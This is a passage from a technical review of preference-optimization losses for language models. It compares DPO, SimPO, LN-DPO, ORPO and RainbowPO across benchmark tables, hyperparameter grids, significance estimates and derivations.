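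### The four set-ups

Meng and colleagues used two model families, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a Base and an Instruct set-up. The Base set-ups follow the UltraChat and UltraFeedback recipe from the first section. The Instruct set-ups started from the developers' own chat models and used new pairs, so that the training answers would resemble what each model already wrote. Each model answered every UltraFeedback prompt five times. PairRM, a model that ranks answers, scored the results, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected answers.

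Meng and colleagues used a batch size of 128 and a single pass through the data for every loss, because these settings worked best in preliminary runs. They also used the Adam optimizer for every loss, although KTO's developers had used a different one. ORPO can be trained directly from the base model, but they started it from the same SFT model as the other losses and report that this worked better. The Mistral-Base score for ORPO seems to be an exception, because it comes from a model that KAIST AI, the lab where ORPO originated, had already released.

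### The scores

Each cell gives the LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard.

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 / 1.3 | 17.1 / 12.6 | 6.2 / 3.3 | 26.0 / 22.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 40.3 / 32.6 |
| IPO | 11.8 / 7.5 | 20.3 / 16.2 | 14.4 / 17.8 | 35.6 / 30.5 |
| KTO | 13.1 / 5.6 | 24.5 / 17.9 | 14.2 / 12.5 | 33.1 / 26.4 |
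| ORPO | 14.7 / 7.0 | 24.5 / 20.8 | 12.2 / 10.8 | 28.5 / 25.8 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 / 9.9 | 27.3 / 16.1 | 17.6 / 17.2 | 41.1 / 33.1 |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 | 22.0 / 23.4 | 44.7 / 33.8 |

SimPO has the highest LC win rate in all four set-ups. It leads DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points and the best of the other methods by 3.6 to 4.8. On Arena-Hard, it has a clear lead only in the Base set-ups. In the Llama-3-Instruct set-up it is 0.7 points ahead of R-DPO, and in the Mistral-Instruct set-up CPO beats it.

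The other methods did badly against DPO. Meng and colleagues write that "many variants of DPO do not empirically present an advantage over standard DPO", and their scores support this. They tested seven methods other than SimPO in four set-ups, and DPO has the higher LC win rate in 25 of the 28 comparisons. R-DPO wins the other three by 0.5, 0.8 and 2.3 points, and even the largest of these gaps could be due to chance. DPO does less well on Arena-Hard, where it loses 8 of the 28 comparisons, five of them in the Mistral-Instruct set-up.

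This ranking of the older methods is probably more trustworthy than SimPO's own place in the table, because Meng and colleagues had a stake in SimPO doing well but no obvious reason to favor DPO over ORPO or KTO. They may still have tuned DPO more carefully than the others, since it was the main baseline.

### Whether chance explains the lead

In the Llama-3-Base set-up, SimPO scores 22.0 and DPO 18.2, with published standard errors of 1.2 and 1.1 points. The difference then has a standard error of $\sqrt{1.2^2 + 1.1^2}$, or 1.6, which makes the lead of 3.8 points about 2.3 standard errors. The other set-ups give similar or stronger results:

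| Set-up | SimPO's lead over DPO (LC) | Standard error of the difference | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 6.4 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 5.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3-Base | 3.8 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 4.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

All four leads exceed the usual threshold of about two standard errors, though this is approximate because the published errors appear to be for the raw win rates, not the LC scores. SimPO's 3.6-point lead over R-DPO in the Llama-3-Instruct set-up is only 1.8 standard errors.

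These errors don't include variation between training seeds. But if all nine methods were equally good and their scores independent, a given method would come first in all four set-ups about once in 6,600 tries, so luck with seeds alone is an unlikely explanation.

It is harder to rule out a consistent bias toward SimPO, such as one from the judge's stylistic preferences. To illustrate SimPO's quality, Meng and colleagues print two answers to the question of how to tell whether someone is interested in a conversation or just being polite. They prefer SimPO's because it organizes its points under headings, while DPO's gives one long list. One example doesn't show whether SimPO's answers are generally more structured, but if they are, part of its lead could reflect formatting, because AlpacaEval 2's length correction does not adjust for structure.

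### Removing and adding the components

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO without length normalization and, separately, with γ = 0 in the two Mistral set-ups. In July 2024 they did the reverse, adding each component to DPO. Each cell again gives the LC win rate, then the Arena-Hard score.

| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 / 11.7 | 30.9 / 20.5 |
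| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9 / 9.4 | 19.1 / 16.3 |
| LN-DPO | 21.0 / 15.2 | 21.7 / 15.6 |
| DPO with an added margin | 15.2 / 10.3 | 23.0 / 14.7 |
| DPO | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 |

Without length normalization, SimPO falls below DPO on LC win rate in both set-ups. Meng and colleagues found that this model produced long, repetitive text. However, β multiplies a sum of log-probabilities in that run instead of an average, and their description of the test doesn't mention a new β. If β stayed at SimPO's usual 2.0 or 2.5, the scale of the loss would grow by a factor of roughly the number of tokens in an answer. The drop of 10 to 13 points may reflect a badly scaled loss as well as the missing normalization.

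Setting the margin γ to zero lowers SimPO's score by 4.7 points on Mistral-Base, leaving it just 1.7 points ahead of DPO. On Mistral-Instruct, where the tuned margin was only 0.3, the score falls by just 1.2 points.

In the reverse test on Mistral-Base, LN-DPO comes within half a point of SimPO, although it keeps the reference model and has no added margin. This complicates the case for dropping the reference model, because almost all of SimPO's gain there could come from dividing by length. The mismatch between DPO's score and the probabilities the model uses to generate text cannot be the main cause of the gain, because LN-DPO has the same mismatch.

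On Mistral-Instruct, LN-DPO scores 5.1 points lower than plain DPO. Meng and colleagues explain that UltraFeedback has a strong length bias, while the chosen and rejected answers in the regenerated pairs have similar lengths, so normalization has little to correct. That explains the lack of a gain, but not the drop. A poorly chosen β might explain the drop, since β must be much larger when it multiplies an average. Meng and colleagues don't give the values they tried in their discussion of this test.

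### What each loss had to choose from

The grids in the paper's first version were as follows. IPO's β appears there as τ.

| Method | Values tried | Configurations, with four learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | β: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 12 |
| KTO | β: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 12 |
| IPO | β: 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 | 16 |
| ORPO | λ: 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 | 16 |
| R-DPO | β: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1; α: 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 | 48 |
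| SimPO | β: 2.0, 2.5; γ: 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 48 |

The learning rates, which set the size of each training step, were 3e-7 (0.0000003), 5e-7, 6e-7 and 1e-6. The last column assumes that Meng and colleagues ran every combination, though they don't say they did. If they did, SimPO had four times DPO's tuning budget.

They also name no validation set, the separate data researchers normally use to choose hyperparameters before the final test. They write that the learning rate "greatly influences the benchmark performance", and that they relied only on automated metrics while developing the Gemma model. They probably chose configurations by their scores on the same benchmarks they report.

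In that case every score in the table is somewhat inflated, because the best of many noisy scores is partly lucky. If all configurations of a loss were equally good and their scores had independent errors of 1.2 points, the best of 12 would be about 2.0 points too high on average, and the best of 48 about 2.7 points too high. SimPO would gain 0.7 points on DPO from its extra configurations, a small part of its lead. R-DPO had as many configurations as SimPO and still finished below DPO in the Llama-3-Base set-up.

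A larger concern is whether the grids contain each loss's best settings. In the four set-ups, SimPO's chosen values were:

| Hyperparameter | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 3e-7 | 5e-7 | 6e-7 | 1e-6 |
| γ | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| β | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Two of the margins and two of the learning rates are at the edge of their grids, so better values may lie outside them. The same two margins, 1.6 and 0.3, fall outside the range of 0.5 to 1.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend for all set-ups. SimPO may be able to score higher than the paper shows, and so may DPO, since no DPO run used a β above 0.1.

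The learning rate can change a score by more than the choice of loss does. When Meng and colleagues later retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at three learning rates, the two right-hand columns, which test math word problems and general knowledge, moved against the chat score:

| Model | LC win rate | GSM8K (math) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, untrained | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
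| SimPO, 4e-7 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, 5e-7 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, 1e-6 | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Changing the learning rate moved the length-controlled win rate by 14.9 points. The configuration that scores best on chat loses 21 points in math, so comparing only peak chat scores can lead to choosing a model that has become worse at other skills. Meng and colleagues had released that checkpoint, and they ran this test after users complained that it had become worse at other tasks.

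DPO can also lower math scores, and whether it or SimPO lowers them more depends on the set-up. In an earlier set of results, SimPO cut Llama-3-Base's GSM8K score from 46.3 to 31.5 and DPO cut it to 38.7, while ORPO raised it to 50.0. On Llama-3-Instruct, SimPO and DPO lowered the score by about the same amount. Meng and colleagues suggest that ORPO avoids the drop because its loss includes an SFT term.

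### Changes between versions

The first version of the paper compared SimPO with DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO and R-DPO. Meng and colleagues later added CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF. The Llama 3 scores of the original six methods did not change, but the claim about Arena-Hard did. They first reported that SimPO beat the best rival on that benchmark by 0.2 to 6.2 points across all set-ups. After adding CPO, they wrote that CPO occasionally surpasses SimPO.

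In July 2024 Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama-3-Instruct comparison with the same kind of data, but labeled the pairs with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, instead of PairRM. DPO's LC win rate rose from 40.3 to 48.2 and IPO's from 35.6 to 46.8. The better labels raised both scores by more than the 4.4 points that had separated SimPO from DPO on the old data. SimPO rose to 53.7 and still led on LC win rate, but its raw win rate equaled DPO's at 47.5, and IPO beat it by 0.1 points on Arena-Hard. Meng and colleagues conclude that a strong starting model and good data reduce the differences between losses.

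The new SimPO run used β = 10 and γ = 3, both far outside the original grid. The account of the update doesn't cover whether the other losses also got wider grids.

The September update added Google's Gemma 2. Meng and colleagues report LC win rates of 71.0, 71.7 and 72.4 for SimPO at three learning rates, and a single DPO result of 67.8. On Arena-Hard, the DPO model scored 58.9, higher than two of the SimPO runs and 0.2 points below the third. SimPO training raised Gemma from 36th to 25th on Chatbot Arena, but Meng and colleagues entered only their best model, so the votes do not show how a DPO-trained Gemma would have ranked.

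### Advice on reproducing the results

The SimPO team released its code and models with tips for repeating the experiments. It calls the learning rate the most critical hyperparameter and recommends trying 3e-7, 5e-7 and 1e-6. At 1e-5, the model may write incoherent or endlessly repeating text. On the advice of researchers at Meta, the team suggests that a β of about 10 may work better than 2.0 or 2.5, and it recommends a γ between 0.25 and 0.4 times β.

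None of the four settings in the paper's main results follows that last rule. Their ratios of γ to β are 0.8, 0.12, 0.5 and 0.56. The published settings are the right ones for reproducing the published scores, but the newer advice is a better starting point for getting the best SimPO model on a new task.

Software changes can also affect the scores. An update to Llama 3's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, sometimes gave prompts two start-of-text markers instead of one. According to SourcePulse's *SimPO by princeton-nlp*, a third-party summary of the code, reproducing the AlpacaEval 2 scores requires version 0.6.2 of that benchmark's software, because later versions changed the evaluation.

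Outside researchers have also found SimPO sensitive to its settings. *SimPER* (2025) proposes a loss with no hyperparameters and cites SimPO's need for tuning as motivation. This argument favors SimPER's own method, but it is consistent with the SimPO team's advice.

### Run time and memory

Meng and colleagues measured about 20 per cent less run time and about 10 per cent less peak memory per chip for SimPO than for DPO in the Llama-3-Base set-up on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The savings arise because SimPO has no reference model, whereas the "vanilla" DPO implementation in their comparison runs one during training. Computing the reference log-probabilities in advance, as Lambert recommends, would remove most of SimPO's memory advantage. Some of the difference in total computation would remain, because the reference model would still have to process each answer once.

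The 10 per cent reduction is also much smaller than the halving of peak memory that Lambert describes. This is probably because a frozen model needs memory only for its weights, while the model in training also needs it for gradients and optimizer state.

The extra tuning can easily outweigh this saving. If a DPO run takes 1 unit of compute and a SimPO run takes 0.8, DPO's 12-configuration grid takes 12 units and SimPO's 48-configuration grid takes 38.4.

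## DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO over full hyperparameter grids

Ahrabian and colleagues trained DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO over full hyperparameter grids and examined the scores of all configurations as well as the best, in a study first released as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024). They objected that many earlier papers had tuned a new loss by grid search but left the baseline at its default settings. The full set of scores shows how much SimPO's larger grid matters. A developer can find a good model in a few tries if most configurations score close to the best one, but needs a longer search if only a narrow band of settings works.

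### The set-up

Ahrabian and colleagues trained Phi-3 Medium, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, on SafeRLHF, a set of human-labeled preference pairs about safety. They tested it on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The two datasets share a purpose but come from different sources, so the setup imitates a released model receiving requests that differ from its training data.

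They first ran SFT with eight combinations of learning rate (1e-6, 3e-6, 1e-5 and 2e-5) and number of passes through the data (one or three), and kept the best model. Each preference loss then started from that model and went through the same eight combinations, multiplied by its own hyperparameters:

| Loss | Values tried | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | β: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 40 |
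| LN-DPO | β: 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 | 48 |
| SimPO | β: 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5; γ: 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 192 |

The counts assume that Ahrabian and colleagues ran every combination. They ran the experiments on a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips, far more hardware than most developers have.

The study scored answers with a small OpenAssistant reward model (1.4 billion parameters) instead of using GPT-4 as a judge. A win means that the reward model scored one answer higher than another answer to the same prompt.

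### Nearly equal peaks

The results below compare the three losses at their best configurations. The paper reports the LN-DPO and SimPO results as percentage changes from DPO, which are converted here to absolute values.

| | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward-model score | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.64 |
| Wins against the dataset's chosen answer | 77.1% | 77.7% | 79.5% |
| Wins against the SFT model's answer | 60.7% | 62.0% | 63.7% |
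| Mean answer length (tokens) | 119.8 | 100.8 | 92.4 |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |

The mean scores lie within 0.05 of each other. In the first version, Ahrabian and colleagues wrote that SimPO and LN-DPO "beat DPO across the board" at their peaks. In the abstract published in April 2025, they wrote that the three losses "perform similarly at their peak", which better describes a gap this small. SimPO also had more chances of a lucky score, because its peak is the best of 192 results and DPO's is the best of 40.

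A later and broader comparison had similar results. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2026) gave all its methods the same tunable parameter and found that the exact score inside the loss mattered less than whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise. DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO are all pairwise.

### What a developer gets from a few random tries

A developer who can do only a few runs will usually miss the best score. The first section's formula for the score to expect from a limited number of tries comes from *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019), a paper about reporting results in language processing. The derivation has three steps.

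Sort the scores of $N$ finished configurations from lowest to highest, $s_1$ to $s_N$, and pick $n$ of them at random, with repeats allowed. The best pick is no higher than $s_i$ only if every pick is at or below $s_i$. A single pick satisfies this with probability $i/N$, so all $n$ picks do with probability $(i/N)^n$. Subtracting the same quantity for the next score down gives the chance that the best pick is exactly $s_i$:

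$$P(\text{best} = s_i) = \left(\tfrac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\tfrac{i-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The expected best is the sum of each score multiplied by its chance. The calculation needs no new training, because any grid or random search already produces the $N$ scores.

Consider two invented losses with five configurations each and the same peak of 70. With three tries, the chances and scores are:

| Configuration, from worst to best | Chance that it is the best of three picks | Steady loss | Fragile loss |
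|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 5.6% | 55 | 30 |
| 3 | 15.2% | 60 | 40 |
| 4 | 29.6% | 65 | 50 |
| 5 | 48.8% | 70 | 70 |
| **Expected best of three** | | **66.0** | **56.9** |

A developer with three tries misses the peak slightly more than half the time. Missing it lowers the score by a few points with the steady loss and by at least 20 with the fragile loss. The expected gap between the two losses is 9.1 points, even though their peaks are equal. With ten tries, the gap shrinks to 1.6 points.

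Dodge and colleagues found cases where the better model depends on the tuning budget. They ran 50 random configurations each of logistic regression and a small neural network to classify film-review sentences by sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about ten tries, and the neural network did better beyond that.

The formula tends to give slightly low answers. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved this bias in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* and derived an unbiased estimate. The bias arises because the formula allows repeated picks, whereas a developer would not knowingly run the same configuration twice. If the three picks in the example must differ, the expected bests rise to 67.5 and 61.0, and the gap falls to 6.5 points. The bias is small when $N$ is much larger than $n$, as it would be for three tries on a grid of 40 or more.

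### Away from the peak

Ahrabian and colleagues plotted the score of every configuration for each loss. SimPO and LN-DPO had higher averages than DPO, and a relatively large share of the DPO runs were worse than the SFT model they started from.

They also compared the models answer by answer, first using each loss's best configuration and then the one that beat 75 per cent of that loss's other configurations. On average, the best of $n$ random picks ranks above a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of the distribution, which is 75 per cent for three picks. The right-hand column is therefore a fair approximation of what a developer who tries three random configurations could expect.

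| Pair | Best configurations | 75th-percentile configurations |
|---|---|---|
| LN-DPO against DPO | 49.5 to 49.0 | 51.8 to 45.7 |
| SimPO against DPO | 51.1 to 47.5 | 54.3 to 44.3 |
| SimPO against LN-DPO | 51.1 to 46.4 | 50.1 to 47.3 |

Each cell gives the percentage of prompts that each side won. The two numbers fall a little short of 100, presumably because of ties.

LN-DPO and DPO are level at the peak, but LN-DPO leads by 6 points one step down. Over the same step, SimPO's lead over DPO grows from 3.6 points to 10, while its lead over LN-DPO shrinks from 4.7 points to 2.9. The study's main result is that DPO's performance drops much faster than that of the other two.

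A test set would need roughly 3,000 prompts, not counting ties, before SimPO's lead over DPO at the peak differed from chance by the usual two standard errors. Its lead at the 75th percentile would need about 400, and LN-DPO's half-point lead over DPO at the peak would need about 200,000.

### Why DPO might fall off faster

The β settings explain part of it. Ahrabian and colleagues found that DPO scored higher with a lower β, but its scores also varied more from run to run. They recommend 0.05 as the best compromise.

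At β = 0.5, the upper end of the grid, DPO's training weight falls to a tenth when the gap reaches 4.4. The loss adds up log-ratios over every token, so in a hundred-token answer a small change per token can produce a gap that large. Training then stalls close to the SFT model. This is consistent with the KL divergence measurements, which show that among the top 10 per cent of configurations, DPO's answers stayed closer to the SFT model than those of the other two losses. Ahrabian and colleagues believe that many DPO runs stayed close because they had failed to learn much, although closeness to the reference is often desirable.

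The variance of DPO's log-ratio grows with the length of the answer, so the same β acts differently on short and long answers. LN-DPO corrects for this by dividing the log-ratio by the answer's length, and Ahrabian and colleagues saw less variation between LN-DPO runs than between DPO runs.

Ahrabian and colleagues also suggest why LN-DPO might tolerate bad labels. LN-DPO can be rewritten as SimPO with a margin that varies by pair, equal to the reference model's average log-probability for the chosen answer minus its average for the rejected one. For the pair worked through in the first section, the averages are −0.95 and −1.04, so the margin is 0.09 per token. If a rater mislabels a pair and the reference model gives the answer marked as rejected a higher average log-probability, the margin turns negative and the loss requires less separation. SimPO uses the same γ for every pair, whether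 or not the label is correct. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it only as a possibility and did not test it on deliberately corrupted labels.

### Shorter answers and drift

At their best configurations, SimPO's answers were 23 per cent shorter than DPO's, and LN-DPO's were 16 per cent shorter. These differences shrank among weaker configurations, and in the top quarter of runs LN-DPO produced more very long answers than DPO did. Meng and colleagues had found that SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's in three of their four set-ups, so the loss doesn't reliably shorten answers. The difference between the two studies may come from the length of the training answers, the model or the 256-token cap that Ahrabian and colleagues placed on every answer.

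Total KL divergence is a sum over tokens, so shorter answers automatically lower it. Ahrabian and colleagues report that SimPO drifted furthest from the SFT model per token across the distribution, even among its best configurations. That is hard to reconcile with their table of averages, where SimPO's best model has a per-token divergence 3.6 per cent below DPO's. They suspect that SimPO's drift could damage other skills, and suggest LN-DPO where that matters. They didn't test other skills, but the math scores in the SimPO paper give some support to this concern.

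### Settings that do not carry over

Ahrabian and colleagues recommend SimPO as the best starting point of the three, with β at 1.0 or 1.5 and γ near 1.2. For LN-DPO, most of the best models had a β between 1.0 and 2.0. Both β ranges include the lowest value on the grid, so lower values might have worked better.

For SimPO, this makes γ 0.8 to 1.2 times β, at least twice the ratio the SimPO team later advised. Ahrabian and colleagues attribute their preference for a low β to the difference in answer length between their training data and that of Meng and colleagues. If that is right, the best β still partly depends on answer length even after dividing by length, and a developer with new data still has to search for it.

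The findings on learning rates also conflict. Meng and colleagues tried no rate above 1e-6 and warn of incoherent text at 1e-5. Ahrabian and colleagues tried rates from 1e-6 to 2e-5, and SimPO still had the best average. They used batches of 256 pairs rather than 128. Doubling the batch size usually permits a higher learning rate, but not one twenty times as high.

### How far the robustness finding can be trusted

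Comparing whole grids is less sensitive to chance than comparing each method's best configuration. A lucky training seed can decide which configuration ranks first, but it barely changes the average of 40 runs or the 75th percentile. A larger grid also gives a method more chances at a high best score, but those extra chances alone don't raise the 75th percentile.

A loss also looks more robust when it is tested only on a narrow range around values already known to work. DPO's β ranges over a factor of 50, from 0.01 to 0.5, while LN-DPO's ranges over a factor of 3.5 and SimPO's over a factor of 2.5. Two of DPO's five values, 0.3 and 0.5, lie well above the range that gave the best results, and they make up 40 per cent of its configurations. Dropping them would raise DPO's 75th percentile, perhaps by a lot, and a developer who has read that 0.05 works well would never try them. The three-tries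 estimate therefore applies to someone who picks configurations at random from these grids.

The reward model used for scoring is the weakest part of the design. Ahrabian and colleagues treat it as an oracle and chose it for its small size and its results on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. But a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 2023 is a crude stand-in for human judgment in 2026, and the scores are not corrected for length or style. If the model gives concise answers higher scores on this dataset, SimPO and LN-DPO would benefit at every configuration, and that would look like robustness.

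All 280 runs used one starting model and one pair of datasets, with answers of about 100 tokens. Evidence from other set-ups is mixed. In the SimPO paper, LN-DPO scored below plain DPO on Mistral-Instruct, and SimPO's score on Llama 3 depended heavily on the learning rate. These results didn't come from full grids, so they don't refute the finding on Phi-3, but three tries with SimPO may not be enough for a developer working with longer chat answers.

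## RainbowPO: testing the variants' components one at a time

SimPO changes DPO's length normalization, reference model and margin at once, so comparing the two complete losses cannot show which change matters. Zhao and colleagues, at Columbia University and the bank Capital One, split more than ten variants into components and added these to DPO one at a time. They followed Rainbow, a 2018 study that did the same with extensions of a reinforcement learning algorithm and then combined the useful ones. They also built a combined method, RainbowPO, which produced the 28.7-point gain on Llama-3-8B-Instruct mentioned earlier.

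### The seven components

Four of the seven components appear in losses described earlier: length normalization, the margin, the reference policy (another name for the reference model, which some variants drop) and the SFT loss on the chosen answer. The other three are:

- The link function converts the score difference $z$ into a loss. DPO uses the logistic link $-\log\sigma(z)$, IPO uses the square $(z-\frac{1}{2})^2$, and SLiC-HF uses a hinge, $\max(0, \delta - z)$, which stops pushing once the difference reaches δ.
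- Contextual scaling multiplies the score difference by a factor φ that varies from pair to pair. The version tested here comes from a variant called MallowsPO and shrinks φ when the reference model is unsure of the next tokens. If its normalized uncertainty is 0.1, φ is 2.3, and at 0.5 it is 0.7.
- Rejection sampling changes the data instead of the loss. It ranks many answers to a prompt by reward, keeps the better ones with higher probability and forms the pair from those it keeps.

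Most of the seven components fit into one formula. In the notation of the first section, with $m_w$ and $m_l$ for the answers' log-probabilities under the reference policy, the loss for one pair is

$$f\left(\phi\left[\frac{\beta(\ell_w - m_w)}{n_w^{\eta}} - \frac{\beta(\ell_l - m_l)}{n_l^{\eta}}\right]\right)$$

where $f$ is the link function and η is 1 with length normalization and 0 without. DPO is the case with the logistic link, φ = 1, η = 0 and the SFT model as the reference. Zhao and colleagues sort the pairwise variants as follows:

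| Variant | Length norm. | Link | Margin | Reference | Contextual scaling | Rejection sampling | SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | logistic | – | SFT model | – | – | – |
| SLiC-HF | – | hinge | – | SFT model | – | – | yes |
| IPO | – | square | – | SFT model | – | – | – |
| CPO | – | logistic | – | none | – | – | yes |
| RSO | – | logistic or hinge | – | SFT model | – | yes | – |
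| ODPO | – | logistic | yes | SFT model | – | – | – |
| ORPO | yes | logistic | – | none | implicit | – | yes |
| WPO | – | logistic | – | SFT model | yes | – | – |
| MallowsPO | – | logistic | – | SFT model | yes | – | – |
| SimPO | yes | logistic | yes | none | – | – | – |
| RainbowPO | yes | logistic | – | mixture | yes | – | – |

Some entries in the table are debatable. The table lists IPO without a margin, although Zhao and colleagues elsewhere include it among the losses that have one, and IPO's fixed target serves much the same purpose. SLiC-HF uses the reference model only in its SFT term, not in its ranking term.

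### ORPO's hidden length normalization

ORPO looks unlike the others because it compares odds, $p/(1-p)$, instead of probabilities. Here $p = e^a$, and $a = \ell/n$ is the answer's average log-probability per token. The log-odds are therefore a function of $a$:

$$g(a) = a - \log(1 - e^{a}), \qquad \text{with slope } \frac{1}{1-e^{a}}$$

Approximating this curve by its tangent at the rejected answer gives $g(a_w) - g(a_l) \approx (a_w - a_l)/(1-p_l)$, so ORPO's preference term is approximately

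$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{1-p_l}\left(\frac{\ell_w}{n_w} - \frac{\ell_l}{n_l}\right)\right)$$

This is SimPO's loss with γ = 0 and with $1/(1-p_l)$ in place of β. For the pair in the first section, the average log-probabilities are −0.9 for the chosen answer and −1.0 for the rejected one. The exact log-odds difference is 0.163, which gives a preference term of 0.615. The approximation gives 0.158 and 0.617. The implied β for this pair is 1.58. It is always above 1 and reaches 2 when the rejected answer's tokens have a typical probability of one half. Because the implied β depends on the rejected answer, the table lists ORPO as having implicit contextual scaling.

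Zhao and colleagues prove that the approximate loss is never below the true one, assuming the chosen answer has the higher average log-probability. That assumption often fails in practice, but the result holds without it. The log-odds curve is convex, so its tangent lies below it on both sides.

The approximation also fits the argument in *ORPO* for using odds. With a larger multiplier inside the sigmoid, the loss becomes small at a smaller separation between the two answers, so the model suppresses the rejected answer less.

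ORPO, which appeared two months before SimPO, already had a length-normalized, reference-free preference term. Zhao and colleagues write that the literature was unaware of the connection between the two methods. That is a little harsh, since Meng and colleagues print ORPO's formula with its average log-probability, though they do not show that the odds ratio nearly reduces to SimPO's score difference.

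### Results for each component

Every run started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Zhao and colleagues made the training pairs using the SimPO team's July 2024 recipe, with ArmoRM as the reward model. They trained for three passes through the data and scored the models on AlpacaEval 2. The DPO baseline's LC win rate was 41.88 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 57.78 with Llama-3-70B. They call this baseline the "base model" in their table, although it has already been trained with DPO.

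The table below gives the change in LC win rate from adding each component, first to DPO and then to LN-DPO.

| Component | To DPO, GPT-4 Turbo | To DPO, Llama-3-70B | To LN-DPO, GPT-4 Turbo | To LN-DPO, Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +2.39 | +3.59 | | |
| Mixed reference policy | −1.70 | +2.89 | +3.18 | +0.54 |
| Contextual scaling | −0.74 | +2.28 | +1.65 | +0.51 |
| Square link | −2.35 | +0.35 | not run | not run |
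| Margin | −0.18 | +1.23 | −1.50 | −0.38 |
| Rejection sampling | +0.99 | +1.08 | −1.05 | −0.34 |
| SFT loss | not run | not run | −4.37 | −0.95 |

Most of these changes are too small to interpret individually, because the difference between two raw win rates here has a standard error of about 2 points and only the drop from the SFT loss is more than twice that. All six additions to DPO raised the score when Llama-3-70B was the judge, but four of them lowered it when GPT-4 Turbo was.

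Length normalization has the best record, but part of its gain may come from a higher learning rate. Zhao and colleagues write that they kept the learning rate fixed and searched only β when they added length normalization, but their list of settings gives a learning rate of 3e-7 for DPO and 1e-6 for LN-DPO. Their β of 10 is also far above the 1.0 to 2.0 that Ahrabian and colleagues found best for LN-DPO on Phi-3.

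Later evidence on length normalization is mixed. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a loss called RMiPO, tests SimPO without length normalization on Mistral-7B-Instruct. This ablation scored 30.5, against 20.3 for DPO. In the SimPO paper, the same ablation scored 19.1, well below DPO. The 11-point gap between the two ablation scores supports the suspicion that the SimPO paper's run had a badly scaled β, although differences in data or evaluation could also explain it.

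To test IPO's square link, Zhao and colleagues tuned DPO and IPO separately, and DPO still won. The paper reports that switching to IPO lowered win rates by 1.21 points, averaged over raw and length-controlled win rates from both judges, but the four changes it lists average 1.71. The best β for IPO was 0.001, which sets the target gap at 500. Unless the gap grows into the hundreds, IPO at that setting pushes the responses in every pair apart with nearly constant force, and the target, which was meant to prevent overfitting, has little effect.

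Adding a margin to DPO also failed to help. Win rates fell steadily as γ rose to 0.5. This is not surprising, because at DPO's best β of 0.01, a margin of 0.5 requires an extra gap of 50. The margin run in the table used γ = 0.001 and β = 0.005, which adds only 0.2 to the required gap and is close to plain DPO. Meng and colleagues also found no benefit when they added a margin to DPO.

The SFT loss did worst, but that result depends on the benchmark. When Meng and colleagues added an SFT loss to SimPO, its LC win rate fell from 53.7 to 41.4, while its accuracy on the math benchmark GSM8K rose from 55.7 to 64.1. Zhao and colleagues tested only chat ability and say they left reasoning for future work.

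### SimPO's margin as a hidden reference policy

A margin helps SimPO and does nothing for DPO, and Zhao and colleagues explain this by reinterpreting it. Suppose a "good policy" existed that ranked every training pair correctly, always by the same amount $c$ in average log-probability. Using it as the reference in LN-DPO gives

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta(a_w - a_l) - \beta c\right)$$

which is SimPO's loss with γ = β$c$. (Their paper sets $c$ equal to γ, which leaves out the factor of β.) SimPO would then have a reference policy after all, and DPO gains nothing from a margin because the SFT model already fills that role.

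This reading cannot be wrong as algebra, because any constant can be written as a log-ratio of some imagined model. It does suggest an experiment, though. If the SFT model and the constant are two reference policies, a mixture might beat both. With $b_w$ and $b_l$ for the SFT model's average log-probabilities, the mixed loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta(a_w - a_l) - \alpha\beta(b_w - b_l) - (1-\alpha)\gamma\right)$$

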